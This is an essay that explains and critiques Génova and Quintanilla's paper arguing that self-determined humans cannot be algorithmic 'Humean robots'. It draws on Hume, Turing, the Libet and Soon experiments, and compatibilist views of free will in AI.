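# "Are human beings humean robots?" by Gonzalo Génova and Ignacio Quintanilla

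## Hume's account of reason and the question the paper asks

*Are human beings humean robots?* (2018) is a ten-page philosophical paper by Gonzalo Génova, a software engineer, and Ignacio Quintanilla, a philosopher. "Humean" refers to David Hume (1711–1776), the Scottish philosopher who called reason the slave of the passions. Génova and Quintanilla ask whether people are as that phrase suggests, able to work out how to get what they want but with no rational say in what they want. They think computers are like this, so they treat this question together with the question of whether people are computers.

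Génova and Quintanilla answer that if human intelligence requires the ability to determine one's own ends, then people are neither the creatures Hume described nor computing machines. They do not claim to have shown that people have this ability, so a reader who thinks human freedom is an illusion can accept every step of the argument and still think so.

An algorithm is, roughly, a rule-based procedure that reaches a desired result in a finite number of steps. Génova and Quintanilla add that it must serve a given purpose, which is important to their argument. A computational machine is a device controlled by algorithms. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who described an idealised machine for carrying out such procedures in 1936 and called it a Logical Computing Machine in 1948. "Robot" in the title means any machine of this kind, whatever its shape and whether it consists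 of metal, living tissue or both. Strong AI is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, not just simulate one. Génova and Quintanilla never use the term, but their conclusion bears on the thesis. If a human mind must be able to choose its own ends, and no algorithm can, then running a program is not enough to have a human mind.

Génova has been in the computer science department of Carlos III University of Madrid since 1999. He qualified as a telecommunications engineer in 1992 and earned a philosophy degree in 1996 and a doctorate in computer engineering in 2003, according to Expanded Reason's *Biography*. He also teaches ethics to engineers. Quintanilla is a psychologist with a doctorate in philosophy, and teaches in the department of educational studies at the Complutense University of Madrid. He works on the philosophy of technology, the subject of his 2012 book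 *Techné*.

The paper was already under review in 2016, when Génova (2016), in *Máquinas computacionales y conciencia artificial*, a Spanish essay on related themes, listed it among his references. The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* put it online in December 2017 and printed it in January 2018. A Portuguese translation followed, which gives Quintanilla his second surname: Génova and Navarro (2022), *São os seres humanos robôs humeanos?*

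### Hume's argument

The famous phrase comes from "Of the influencing motives of the will" in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), book 2, part 3, section 3. Hume thinks that reason and passion never fight for control of a person. He is rejecting a view, found in both philosophy and common life, that they do fight and that the virtuous person is the one in whom reason wins. He uses "passion" broadly for what people would now call emotions, feelings and desires.

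Hume begins by arguing that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". All reasoning, he says, is either about abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or about causes and effects, which we learn from experience. When a merchant adds up his account with someone, the arithmetic affects what he does only because he wants to pay his debt. Causal reasoning likewise directs an impulse that is already there. A person expects pleasure or pain from something, feels drawn to it or repelled by it, and then reasons about how to bring it about or avoid it. If he were indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning that one produces the other would not move him to act.

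Hume infers from this that reason cannot hold a passion back either. "Nothing can oppose or retard the impulse of passion, but a contrary impulse", he writes. To restrain someone's anger, reason would have to supply a contrary impulse, and without the anger to oppose it, that impulse would have moved the person by itself. But Hume has just argued that reason cannot move anyone by itself. So whatever restrains the anger must be another passion, and Hume concludes: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

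The inference from "cannot move" to "cannot restrain" looks sound if restraining someone takes the same kind of force as moving him. The premise that all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical is easier to reject. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, complains that it begs the question. Anyone who believes that people can reason their way to a decision will call this a third kind of reasoning, and Hume has given them no reason to give up that belief.

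Hume also argues that a passion does not represent anything. A man's anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his height does. Only what represents the world can be true or false, and only what can be true or false can conflict with reason. Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable, but only loosely, when someone fears or hopes for a thing that does not exist or chooses means that will not work, and even then the fault lies in the belief. This is why he notoriously remarks that a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. Hume has plenty to say against such a preference, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* points out, but the objection has to come from feeling, because reason alone cannot distinguish between the two options.

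Hume thinks reason often seems to overrule desire because some passions are calm. Benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children can govern what a person does while causing hardly any commotion, so people mistake their influence for reasoning. A man has strength of mind when his calm passions usually prevail over his violent ones. Hume says that which passions prevail in a particular case depends on "the general character or present disposition of the person".

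### Passions with weights

The slogan and the claim that only a passion can oppose a passion are both Hume's, and Génova and Quintanilla build a model on them. As they read him, Hume hoped to understand the mind as Newton had understood the cosmos. Passions pull a person in various directions, much as physical forces act on a body, and behaviour is the resulting equilibrium, which tends to preserve inner calm. A person uses reason to find the course of action that best satisfies the passions for the least effort. This is instrumental reason, which works out the means to given ends but doesn't choose or judge those ends. Génova and Quintanilla use the term "Humean robot" for an intelligence that has only instrumental reason and uses it to serve predetermined goals.

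The mechanical comparison is fair, because Hume makes it himself in the same section. He remarks that a trivial good can sometimes produce a stronger desire than the greatest enjoyment, and that this is no more surprising than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds because of its position.

Forces are less help when someone has several passions and cannot satisfy them all. For this case, Génova and Quintanilla borrow from engineering a function that combines many objectives into one. It might be a weighted average of how well an action satisfies each passion, though they allow for other ways of combining them. The agent maximises the result. Their example is a person who wants to steal something and is afraid of going to prison. They give no figures, so the ones below are invented for illustration. Each option gets a score out of ten for gain and another for safety, and the total is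 the weighted sum of the two.

| Option | Gain | Safety | Total if gain weighs 0.7 and safety 0.3 | Total if gain weighs 0.3 and safety 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Refrain | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

With the first pair of weights, the person steals, by 7.6 to 3.0. With the weights reversed, the person refrains, by 7.0 to 4.4. On these scores, the person steals whenever the weight of gain is above 4/9, or about 0.44. The thief and the honest citizen may be equally clever and well informed, and both may calculate correctly. They differ only in their weights, which neither of them arrived at by reasoning.

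Reasoning can still change what the person does, because it can change the scores. If the would-be thief, with gain weighted at 0.7, learns that the necklace in the window is glass, the score for gain might drop from 10 to 1. The total for stealing is then 1.3, against 3.0 for refraining, and he is no longer tempted. Hume gives a similar example, in which he longs for a fruit until someone convinces him that it does not taste as he imagined. But on this model the thief cannot discover by reasoning that 0.7 was the wrong weight to put on gain. Génova and Quintanilla say that the weights, like the passions, are pre-rational or meta-rational. A defender of the model can also explain why people often seem to argue themselves into new priorities. If the thief thinks of his children visiting him in prison and puts the stone down, the thought has stirred up another passion, love of his children,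 which has its own weight.

None of this arithmetic is in Hume. The nearest thing to the weights is his remark about character and disposition, and the fit there is quite good. The fit is worse for the maximising. In the model, reason has a last job to do once the passions have registered their pull, which is to compute the totals and pick the larger. Hume describes no such job. The passions contend, and one of them prevails. He even says that a man who prefers what he himself acknowledges to be his lesser good does nothing contrary to reason, whereas an optimiser that takes the 3.0 over the 7.6 has made a mistake. (The cases are not quite parallel, since the weights measure the pull of a passion and not the size of a good. But it is hard to find anything in Hume that would count as getting the sum wrong.)

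The model also leaves the will with very little to do. Once the best option is known, the authors say, the will only has to give the order to start, which nobody would properly call deciding. Hume might not have minded, since in *Of the will and direct passions* he describes the will as only an "internal impression", the thing a person feels when knowingly setting an action going. Génova and Quintanilla see such a small role for the will as a radical denial of human freedom in the ordinary sense, and it is a large part of what they want to resist.

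### Whether Hume was a Humean

Philosophers commonly use "Humean" for the view that instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to one's ends, is the only kind of practical rationality. It is doubtful that Hume held this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), and Millgram argues that he did not hold it in the *Treatise*.

Millgram's case depends on what it is to be a slave. An instrumentalist thinks that someone who wants an end and sees what it takes must also want the means, or be irrational. That gives reason some authority over the passions, which a slave would not have. Hume's arguments, if they work at all, leave reason without even this authority, because they conclude that no reasoning, including reasoning about means, ends in a motive to act. Suppose a man wants a persimmon, then realises that it is unripe and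 will taste chalky, and still wants to eat it. Most people would stop wanting it. On Millgram's reading of Hume, that is just how most people happen to be built, and the man who still wants the fruit has made no error.

The philosopher John Broome gives a more alarming example, in which a hotel guest wants to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the window is the only way out, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive. An instrumentalist will call this irrational. Hume has trouble doing so, because he thinks only false beliefs can make someone irrational, and the guest has none.

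Millgram also explains why Hume would hold such a strange view. In the *Treatise*, Hume thinks of ideas as something like mental pictures, and he distinguishes beliefs from memories and fancies only by their vividness. Desire has no place on that scale, because making a belief more vivid makes it firmer but never turns it into a desire. So Hume had to treat passions as states that picture nothing, which left reasoning with nothing in them to work on. He gave up the single scale in an appendix to the *Treatise*. His later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* drops the arguments that Millgram traces to that scale, and it contains a passage that sounds instrumentalist. If Millgram is right, the Hume whom Génova and Quintanilla describe is more like the later Hume than the earlier one they quote.

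Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard have also read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason, but Kieran Setiya has argued against that reading, and the question remains open. Hume never says explicitly whether ignoring the known means to one's end is contrary to reason. The most useful point for the paper comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, which notes that on either interpretation Hume denies that reason can evaluate the ends people set themselves. Génova and Quintanilla need only this claim about ends, which holds whichever side is right about means. The dispute could still undermine their description of reason as an optimiser.

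Génova and Quintanilla seem to have anticipated some of this. They grant that the slogan has a precise historical meaning and say that they are going beyond it, taking from Hume a suggestive description of instrumental reason that anticipates the algorithmic model of intelligence. This is reasonable and protects the main argument, since one can define a Humean robot as an intelligence that serves predetermined goals, and ask whether people are like that, without relying on the *Treatise*. If Millgram is right, the term "Humean robot" is slightly misleading.

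The disclaimer is a weaker defence of the claims that really are about history. Génova and Quintanilla say that people today feel tempted to regard themselves as sophisticated biological robots only because they had first accepted Hume's view of reason. They offer very little evidence for this large causal claim. Someone could surely come to think this way from neuroscience, or from using computers, without holding any view about reason and the passions. Showing that people are not Humean robots would also not be enough to refute Hume, who may never have thought that they were.

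Génova and Quintanilla also say in their abstract that Hume's view implies that reason has "predetermined objectives it cannot question". The word "predetermined" does not fit easily with the *Treatise*, where the passions come and go and are not a set fixed in advance. Some are instincts originally implanted in human nature, but many others arise when a person expects some pleasure or pain and disappear when the expectation does. Elsewhere the paper says more carefully that the ends of human behaviour need not be completely settled, so long as reason does not select or rank them. This is faithful to Hume, but it is a weaker claim than we would ordinarily make about a washing machine, whose purpose somebody fixed before it was switched on.

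## Why the paper says an algorithm cannot question its purpose

Génova thinks that every machine, computers included, has a purpose because somebody gave it one. He argues for this in *Máquinas computacionales y conciencia artificial*, his 2016 comment on a book about consciousness by the philosopher Juan Arana. Arana defines a machine as any combination of material elements whose actions are exclusively physical. Génova objects that this would make the Solar System a machine, which he thinks it obviously is not, because nobody designed it. If an alien civilisation had chosen the size of the Sun and the orbits of the planets so that life could arise on Earth, the Solar System would be a machine, even though every planet would move exactly as it does now.

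Génova also imagines an engineer who finds a strange device in an attic. It repeats the same movement every 24 hours and one minute. Perhaps the maker wanted a clock and built one that runs slow. Perhaps the maker wanted a period of exactly 24 hours and one minute, and the device works perfectly. Or perhaps the maker had something else in mind, and the regular movement is an accident. Génova says no conceivable experiment could settle which is right, so the engineer has to ask the maker or read the manual.

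This is too strong. Engineers often work out what unfamiliar devices are for. Génova acknowledges this, but suggests calling it guessing. In a seminar the following year, *La abducción de la causa final*, Génova (2017) even said that there can be no empirical evidence of design. Archaeologists had no maker to ask about the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device. But one of its gears appears to have had 223 teeth, and eclipses repeat in a cycle of 223 lunar months. This is very good evidence, though not proof, that somebody built it to predict eclipses.

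Génova is more convincing when he says that a purpose is not one of the parts of a machine. A clock's purpose explains why the clock is as it is, much as Aristotle's "final cause" does, but it exerts no force on the hands or anything else.

### Arana's reply

Arana (2016), in *Los límites de la explicación*, replied in the same issue of the journal. He grants that engineers cannot do without purposes. An engineer starts with a problem to solve, so would not call something a machine if nobody meant it for anything. But Arana's book is about whether natural science can explain the mind, and his opponents, the naturalists, believe that human intentions come from material systems that have no purpose behind them. If they are right, the machine builder's intentions also come from something without a purpose, and Génova cannot assume otherwise in a debate with them.

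Arana adds that philosophers have used "machine" in a wider sense for centuries. La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century author of *Man a Machine*, was an atheist, and the human machine he described served no human or divine purpose. Descartes called the body a machine made of earth, and Leibniz distinguished natural machines from artificial ones. Arana wants a word for things like cells and volcanoes, whose parts function as a unit although nobody intended them to, and he offers to adopt another word if Génova can suggest one that sounds all right. He agrees with Génova that La Mettrie was wrong about people. But if the meaning of "machine" were enough to show this, he says, he need not have written his book, because a dictionary would have refuted the naturalists for him. (Génova had in fact cited the dictionary of the Royal Spanish Academy in his own support.)

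Arana seems to be right about this, and his complaint applies equally to the 2018 paper, which relies on definitions even more openly.

### The premise

Génova and Quintanilla start from Turing's account of an effective, or mechanical, method as one that a Turing machine can carry out. They concede that computer scientists have no agreed definition of an algorithm, and they take theirs from Robin Hill, a philosopher of computer science. Hill first defines an algorithm as "a finite, abstract, effective, compound control structure, imperatively given" (as quoted in *A Specification's Realm*, 2025). This means a finite set of commands, built up from simpler steps, that something can carry out. Hill considers this definition incomplete because it leaves out what the algorithm does, so she adds "accomplishing a given purpose under given provisions". Génova and Quintanilla agree completely, saying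 that an algorithm does something for someone and doesn't simply happen.

Génova and Quintanilla draw on Peter Kroes, a philosopher of technology, who holds that technical artefacts have a dual nature, consisting of a physical structure and a function. A stopped clock obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does, and people can call it broken only because they know what it is for. They conclude that nobody can define a machine without referring to its purpose.

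Génova and Quintanilla compare two chess machines. An engineer designs the first to win. The second plays with some randomness, or limits its own strength, so that a human opponent can enjoy the game and learn from it without giving up too soon. The second machine will often lose by design. If the first loses, it has failed, because it cannot choose to lose or exchange the goal of winning for another. The designers fixed each machine's purpose in advance.

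Génova and Quintanilla therefore claim in the abstract of *Are human beings humean robots?* that an algorithm "cannot question its purpose, because it would cease to be an algorithm". This "cannot" is a matter of definition, as in "a bachelor cannot be married". A bachelor is able to marry, but he is then no longer a bachelor. Génova and Quintanilla accept the same consequence for machines. They say that a washing machine able to decide to stop washing would no longer be a washing machine, and that a robot able to select its own goals would still be an electronic device but no longer a robot. The premise therefore leaves open whether a particular piece of hardware will stick to its task, and only settles what to call it if it does not.

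Hill's definition is also too weak for Génova and Quintanilla's argument. It requires an algorithm to have a purpose, but not to keep the same one. A procedure that replaced one purpose with another would still meet this requirement, so they must add that the purpose is fixed beforehand.

### Programs that change their goals

Génova and Quintanilla argue that even a program that changes its goals obeys a meta-goal, a higher-order goal by which it selects or ranks the others. A delivery robot might abandon a parcel when its battery runs low and go to recharge. It does so because recharging serves its deliveries in the long run, or because its designers ranked a flat battery as worse than a late parcel. The robot cannot decide to stop selecting goals in this way.

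This answer is convincing for the delivery robot, but less so for a program that can rewrite the code it uses to rank its goals. Suppose that after a year of rewriting, nothing remains of the original ranking. The program could still be said to obey its first meta-goal, but only in the sense that its earlier states fixed its later ones, and in that sense a stone rolling downhill has a meta-goal too. If Génova and Quintanilla mean this, their premise is about determinism rather than purposes, and they would have to argue that nothing can choose its ends if its earlier states fix its later ones.

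Génova and Quintanilla could instead say that the meta-goal is whatever the designer wanted from the program. Rewriting the program would not change that meta-goal, because what the designer wanted in the past does not depend on what the program does now. But for the same reason, the meta-goal does not limit what the program may come to pursue.

### Free particles and human computers

Génova and Quintanilla consider another way computers might be free. Panpsychists think everything in the universe is conscious to some degree. One might similarly think everything has some freedom, and a theorem that the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published in 2006 seems to support this. If particles are free, perhaps computers are too, since they consist of particles.

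Conway and Kochen imagine two distant experimenters who each have one of a pair of entangled particles and choose the directions in which to measure a property called spin. According to quantum mechanics, the results for any three perpendicular directions must follow a certain pattern. No list of results fixed in advance could fit that pattern for every set of directions the experimenters might choose. Measurements on the two particles in the same direction must also agree, although no signal can pass between them in time. Conway and Kochen prove from this that if the experimenters' choices are not a function of the past, the particles' responses are not either. They call both "free", but for the particle this means only that nothing earlier fixes the result, not that it has ends or can choose them.

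Génova and Quintanilla do not dispute the theorem or panpsychism. They reply that engineers build a computer to neutralise whatever freedom or randomness its components have. If a stray particle makes the machine give the wrong answer, the computation has broken down rather than exercised any freedom. The same is true when the components are people. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, teams carried out procedures designed by Turing and others. On this account, they worked as a computer only because the organisation suppressed individual initiative. If one member had refused a subtask, the group would no longer have been running the algorithm.

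The reply works because freedom in the parts does not make the whole free, and engineers do work hard to correct stray errors. Many programs use randomness deliberately, as the second chess machine may, but the designer decides where to allow it. The paper's account of the history is rather too neat. In October 1941 Turing and three colleagues bypassed their superiors and wrote to Churchill to ask for more staff, so Bletchley Park evidently needed some initiative as well as discipline.

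The example also shows that the parts of a system can have purposes that the whole lacks. While carrying out the procedure, the clerks had ends of their own, such as getting home for supper, that were unrelated to it. This leaves open whether the reverse could also happen, so that a system with a fixed purpose contains or produces someone with other ends.

### What Turing said about initiative

Génova and Quintanilla think that Turing saw lack of freedom as essential to a computing machine. They cite his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, where he remarks that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine, meaning one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions. They take strict discipline to mean that the man does not question the rules or the purpose of what he is doing. This is a fair reading, because a clerk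 who improves on the instructions is no longer carrying them out.

But Turing thought intelligence required more than carrying out instructions. *The New Machine* recounts that he had already argued, in a 1939 paper on logic, that no formal system could wholly do without intuition, by which he meant spontaneous judgements that do not result from conscious reasoning. Later in the 1948 report, he says that turning a brain or a machine into a universal machine is the most extreme form of discipline, and that "discipline is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He calls the missing ingredient initiative. Génova and Quintanilla could agree with him up to this point.

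Turing then says the task is to find out what initiative is in people and try to copy it in machines. He suggests two methods and thinks both are worth trying. One is to start with a fully disciplined machine and graft initiative onto it, letting it make more and more of its own choices until its behaviour follows from a few general principles and nobody needs to interfere. The other is to start with an unorganised machine, which he compares to the cortex of an infant, and train it in discipline and initiative together. The first method is the awkward one for Génova and Quintanilla, because the machine that acquires initiative is an ordinary programmed computer.

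Génova and Quintanilla could reply that Turing's initiative is not the ability to choose one's ends. His typical example of a problem that requires initiative is to find a number with some stated property, where the end is given and only the method has to be found. This seems right. Turing was not claiming that machines could set their own purposes, but he was not denying it either. His phrase about strict discipline describes how a person can imitate a universal machine, which tells us little about what such a machine could be programmed to do.

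### Computation without a purpose

Génova and Quintanilla say that they did not invent the idea that an algorithmic machine has a predefined goal, and that their definition follows the tradition Turing began. But Turing's 1936 definition does not include a purpose. It describes a machine with a finite number of states that moves along a tape divided into squares. The machine's state and the symbol on the current square determine what it prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

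| State | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| b | Prints 0 and moves right | c |
| c | Moves right | e |
| e | Prints 1 and moves right | k |
| k | Moves right | b |

The machine prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each digit. The table describes the machine completely without giving a purpose for the digits. It also has no final result, since in 1936 Turing was interested in machines that never stop printing. Génova and Quintanilla's phrase "desired result" is closer to later summaries of what an effective method is.

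Hill would say that the table is therefore not yet an algorithm. William Rapaport disagrees. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (2015), he describes learning to use a spreadsheet. His assistant told him to enter numbers in two cells and a formula in a third, and he did so without knowing that he was adding. Knowing the purpose would have helped him understand what he was doing, but the sum would have been the same. Rapaport concludes that algorithms can have purposes but do not need them.

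He also discusses an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which one computer plays chess and another simulates the Six Day War, but both go through exactly the same internal steps. They are running two different algorithms if the purpose is part of the algorithm, but the same one if only the procedure counts.

Hill's view has some support. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 has made a mistake, and it is hard to explain the mistake without saying what the calculator was supposed to do. For this reason, some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, hold that a physical system computes only if computing is its function. One can therefore accept the premise that algorithms have purposes. But the argument needs a particular kind of purpose, and the chess and war machines suggest that algorithms do not have that kind. Swapping the two machines' purposes would not change any step that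 either takes. Génova's own point about the clock supports the same conclusion, because a purpose that exerts no force on the parts cannot prevent them from doing anything.

### The maker's purpose and the agent's goals

Suppose scientists scan a woman's brain and write a program that simulates it neuron by neuron. The program's purpose is to test a drug for epilepsy, and at each step it only calculates which neurons fire next. Suppose the simulation is accurate, so the simulated woman talks and deliberates as the original would. One day she wonders whether to give up law for music, and after months of agonising she decides to do it.

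The program has not questioned its purpose. It still calculates which neurons fire, and the scientists still want to know about the drug. It also did not choose music by consulting a meta-goal about careers, because its code contains only equations for neurons. The simulated woman revised her own goals, which the program never had. So even if Génova and Quintanilla are right that an algorithm cannot question its purpose, an agent produced by running the algorithm might still be able to question its own goals.

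Génova and Quintanilla might answer that the simulated woman does not really deliberate, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. That may be true, but it needs an argument about minds and simulation, which the definition of an algorithm doesn't provide. Or they might say that the scientists could never write the program, because free behaviour is not computable and so cannot be accurately simulated. They do claim that free behaviour is not computable, but they infer this from the premise that an algorithm cannot determine its own purpose, so they cannot also use it to defend the step from that premise to a claim about what the simulated woman can do.

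## The argument from self-determination

Génova and Quintanilla need an account of freedom to move their argument from machines to people. They describe three ways behaviour might come about, which they call hetero-determination, indetermination and self-determination.

In hetero-determination, a being's response depends entirely on the stimuli it receives and how it processes them. A computer gets its programs and ways of evaluating things from a programmer, and a person gets the equivalent from genes, upbringing and surroundings. The would-be thief who weighs gain against safety, with weights he never chose, is hetero-determined.

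Génova and Quintanilla illustrate the paradoxes of such behaviour with Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave the story a mathematical form in a paper he wrote in 1984 and published in 2012. According to Lamport's principle, nothing can be guaranteed to choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a quantity that varies continuously. An ass that starts near the left bale goes left, and one that starts near the right bale goes right. If the ass's position after a given time depends continuously on where it started, some starting point in the middle must leave it still between the bales, however long that time is.

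This is a real problem for engineers, but it does not distinguish robots from people. If human bodies also obey continuous physical laws, Lamport's principle applies to a person choosing between two sandwiches.

Indetermination adds chance, either in how the being evaluates its options or in how it carries out the result. In practice, this chance lets the ass reach its hay, and it makes behaviour harder to predict. Génova and Quintanilla think indetermination adds nothing else important, and they are surely right. Suppose the thief rolls a die before each theft and goes home if it shows a six. He now steals less often, but he has no more control over how much he cares about money.

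Self-determination is what remains if freedom is not an illusion. In the weak form, a person already has an end and can choose whether to pursue it and by what means. Génova and Quintanilla allow that the choice of means may be computable, so the important part is the option not to pursue the end. In the strong form, which they prefer, people choose their own ends and so decide what they want to become.

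The weak form is hard to defend on its own. If someone declines an end because another matters more to her, a follower of Hume will say that she acted on her stronger passion. To resist this, Génova and Quintanilla would have to say that she also has some control over which end matters more to her, which is most of what the strong form claims.

### The experiments of Libet and Soon

Génova and Quintanilla cite two famous experiments often taken to show that freedom is an illusion. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of students who flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. Each student watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. The team averaged the recordings over series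 of 40 movements and had usable data from five students.

A slow change in voltage, known as the readiness potential, precedes voluntary movements. Libet and colleagues compared when it began with when students reported first feeling the wish to move. When every movement in a series felt spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish on average, and never less than about 150 milliseconds before. When the students had done some planning, the average gap was about 800 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding on it.

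In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues gave people a choice between two buttons, one for each index finger. The participants lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. They pressed either button when they felt the urge, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A computer program trained on the scans could predict the choice better than chance from activity in the frontopolar cortex seven seconds before the reported decision. The scanner's signal lags behind brain activity, so the team estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds.

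Although the predictions came strikingly early, they were right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, according to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (2013), when guessing would give 50. A bias that slight leaves plenty of room for the person to choose the other option. Medical Xpress (2008) quotes the researchers as saying that they did not yet know where the final decision is made, or whether a person can still reverse what the brain has prepared.

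Libet's result faces a different difficulty. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. Suppose that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that a person with no reason to move at any particular time moves when this activity happens to cross a threshold. The average will then show a steady rise before movement, although the decision comes only later, when the activity crosses the threshold. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) warns that the evidence for this model is so far only indirect. But if the model is plausible, an early readiness potential does not show that the brain has already decided.

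Even if the brain decides first, we may not have lost control. *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (Practical Ethics, 2008) points out that this depends on whether "we" are our conscious selves or the whole system of mind, brain and body. Libet himself did not give up on free will. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) recounts that he thought a conscious person could still veto an act that had begun unconsciously.

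Génova and Quintanilla use the experiments against philosophers who think that freedom is compatible with hetero-determination, though they do not accept that the experiments refute freedom. They argue that if people feel an unconscious cause in the brain would make their freedom an illusion, they must ordinarily mean by freedom something that such a cause would rule out. This is a reasonable point about why the experiments cause alarm, but neither experiment tested the kind of freedom the paper is about, which is the freedom to choose one's own ends, including what to live for. The experimenters supplied the end, which was to move a hand or press a button, and the participants chose only when to do it or which finger to use.

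### The proof

Génova and Quintanilla summarise their argument with three sets. A contains the algorithmic beings, whose behaviour an algorithm computes. H contains the Humean beings, whose behaviour obeys predetermined goals. S contains the self-determined beings, which can freely choose whether to pursue a given end or can determine their own ends. With "⇒" for "implies" and "¬" for "not", the proof is:

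A ⇒ H

S ⇒ ¬H

Therefore S ⇒ ¬A

The proof is valid. A self-determined being is not Humean, by the second premise. Every algorithmic being is Humean, by the first premise, so a self-determined being is not algorithmic either. (In the prose of the Portuguese translation, the second premise is only that being self-determined does not imply being Humean. This is too weak, since some self-determined beings could then still be Humean, but the formula is correct.) If all human beings are self-determined, then none of them is Humean or algorithmic.

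Both premises are true by definition, as Génova and Quintanilla more or less acknowledge. Proving things from definitions is fine, but "predetermined goals" then has to mean the same thing in both premises, and the phrase has at least three possible meanings.

| Meaning of "predetermined goal" | Is every algorithmic being Humean? | Is every self-determined being non-Humean? |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose for which someone made the being | Yes, if algorithms have purposes by definition | No |
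| An end that the being itself pursues and cannot question | Not shown | Yes, by definition |
| An end that earlier causes fix | Yes, if the algorithm involves no chance | Only if freedom is incompatible with determinism |

The first row fails because a person can be made for a purpose and still grow up to choose her own ends, as when parents have a child partly so that she can donate bone marrow to a sick brother. The second row fails, or at least has a gap, because of cases like the simulated woman who gives up law for music while the program running the simulation keeps calculating which neurons fire. On the third meaning, the proof needs a further premise about determinism, which many philosophers reject.

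So the proof is valid if one meaning is used throughout, but no single meaning makes both premises true by definition alone. The proof looks stronger than it is because the first premise is most natural with the first meaning, and the second premise is most natural with the second meaning.

Génova and Quintanilla do not claim to have shown that people are free. They also leave aside the problem of how mind and body interact, saying only that they do not regard Descartes's dualism as a valid solution, and the moral problem of whether it matters which ends a person chooses.

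A ten-page paper can fairly set the mind-body problem aside, but Génova and Quintanilla go on to make claims that bear on it. They say that if ordinary freedom is real, the material body and what happens in it do not determine behaviour by themselves, even statistically. Later they say that humans are undoubtedly physical systems. The two views may be compatible, but readers would like to know what else helps determine behaviour if it is neither the body, nor chance, nor an immaterial soul.

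### Whether free behaviour is computable

Génova and Quintanilla argue that an algorithm cannot determine its own purpose, then restate the point "in other words" as the claim that free behaviour is not computable. The second claim is different because it is about which behaviour an algorithm could produce, not what kind of thing an algorithm is.

Taken literally, the second claim is false of all observed behaviour. Suppose someone records what a woman does in every second of an eighty-year life. The record has about 2.5 billion entries. A simple program could contain the whole list and print it in order, reproducing everything she did, including her free choices. Nobody could write this program until after she died, so it couldn't predict her behaviour. But "computable" means only that some program gives the right output, and such a program exists for every finite list.

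Génova and Quintanilla might reply that they also care about what she would have done in other circumstances. This makes the list much longer, but it is still finite if she can tell apart only finitely many circumstances in a lifetime. They might say instead that there is no fact about what she would have done, because she was free to do either thing. Then there is no function for a program to compute, but this is also true of a truly random coin, and they have already said that randomness is not freedom.

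Uncomputable behaviour would not have to be free either. Génova and Quintanilla allow that something could pursue predetermined goals and be physically determined without being algorithmic in Turing's sense. Whether behaviour is computable therefore does not settle whether it is free. If the definitions hold, nothing that merely runs an algorithm is free, however it behaves. But this is a claim about what a being is, and the paper's closing statement that algorithmic robots cannot emulate human behaviour does not follow from it.

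### Compatibilism and free will in AI

Compatibilists think that an action can be free even if prior causes determine it. Génova and Quintanilla note that Hume defended this view in his *Enquiry* of 1748. A compatibilist can accept that people choose and revise their ends, and add that a sufficiently complicated chain of causes can produce these choices. A woman who gives up smoking after thinking hard about her children has changed her priorities, whether or not a perfect physicist could have predicted it.

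Génova and Quintanilla respond only briefly to Daniel Dennett, the best-known recent compatibilist. They say his arguments confirm that he thinks freedom is an illusion produced by the brain and cannot influence behaviour. This is unfair to Dennett, who wrote two books defending free will. List (2025) explains in *Can AI systems have free will?* that Dennett considered it an evolved capacity that helps people navigate complicated surroundings. Génova and Quintanilla may think that such a capacity does not deserve to be called freedom, but that is a reason to call it something else, and they would still have to argue for it.

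Génova and Quintanilla rely on common sense, which does not clearly support them. List, a philosopher in Munich, agrees that people tend to picture a free choice as a fork in the road. But he points out that judges distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without asking whether the criminal had control over everything that formed his character. In a survey List cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

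List himself thinks a being has free will if it meets three conditions. It must act on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose between, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. He thinks an AI system could meet all three, even if its algorithms are deterministic.

The second condition is hard to meet, because a deterministic program can only ever do one thing next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, a delivery program might want to arrive by noon and believe that both the coast road and the inland road are open. Many exact states of the computer's memory fit this description, and some lead to the coast road and others to the inland road. Both roads are therefore possible given only the program's beliefs and desires, even though its exact memory state allows only one. List thinks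 that possibility at the level of beliefs and desires is what matters for choice, because explanations of what agents do refer to beliefs and desires, not to logic gates.

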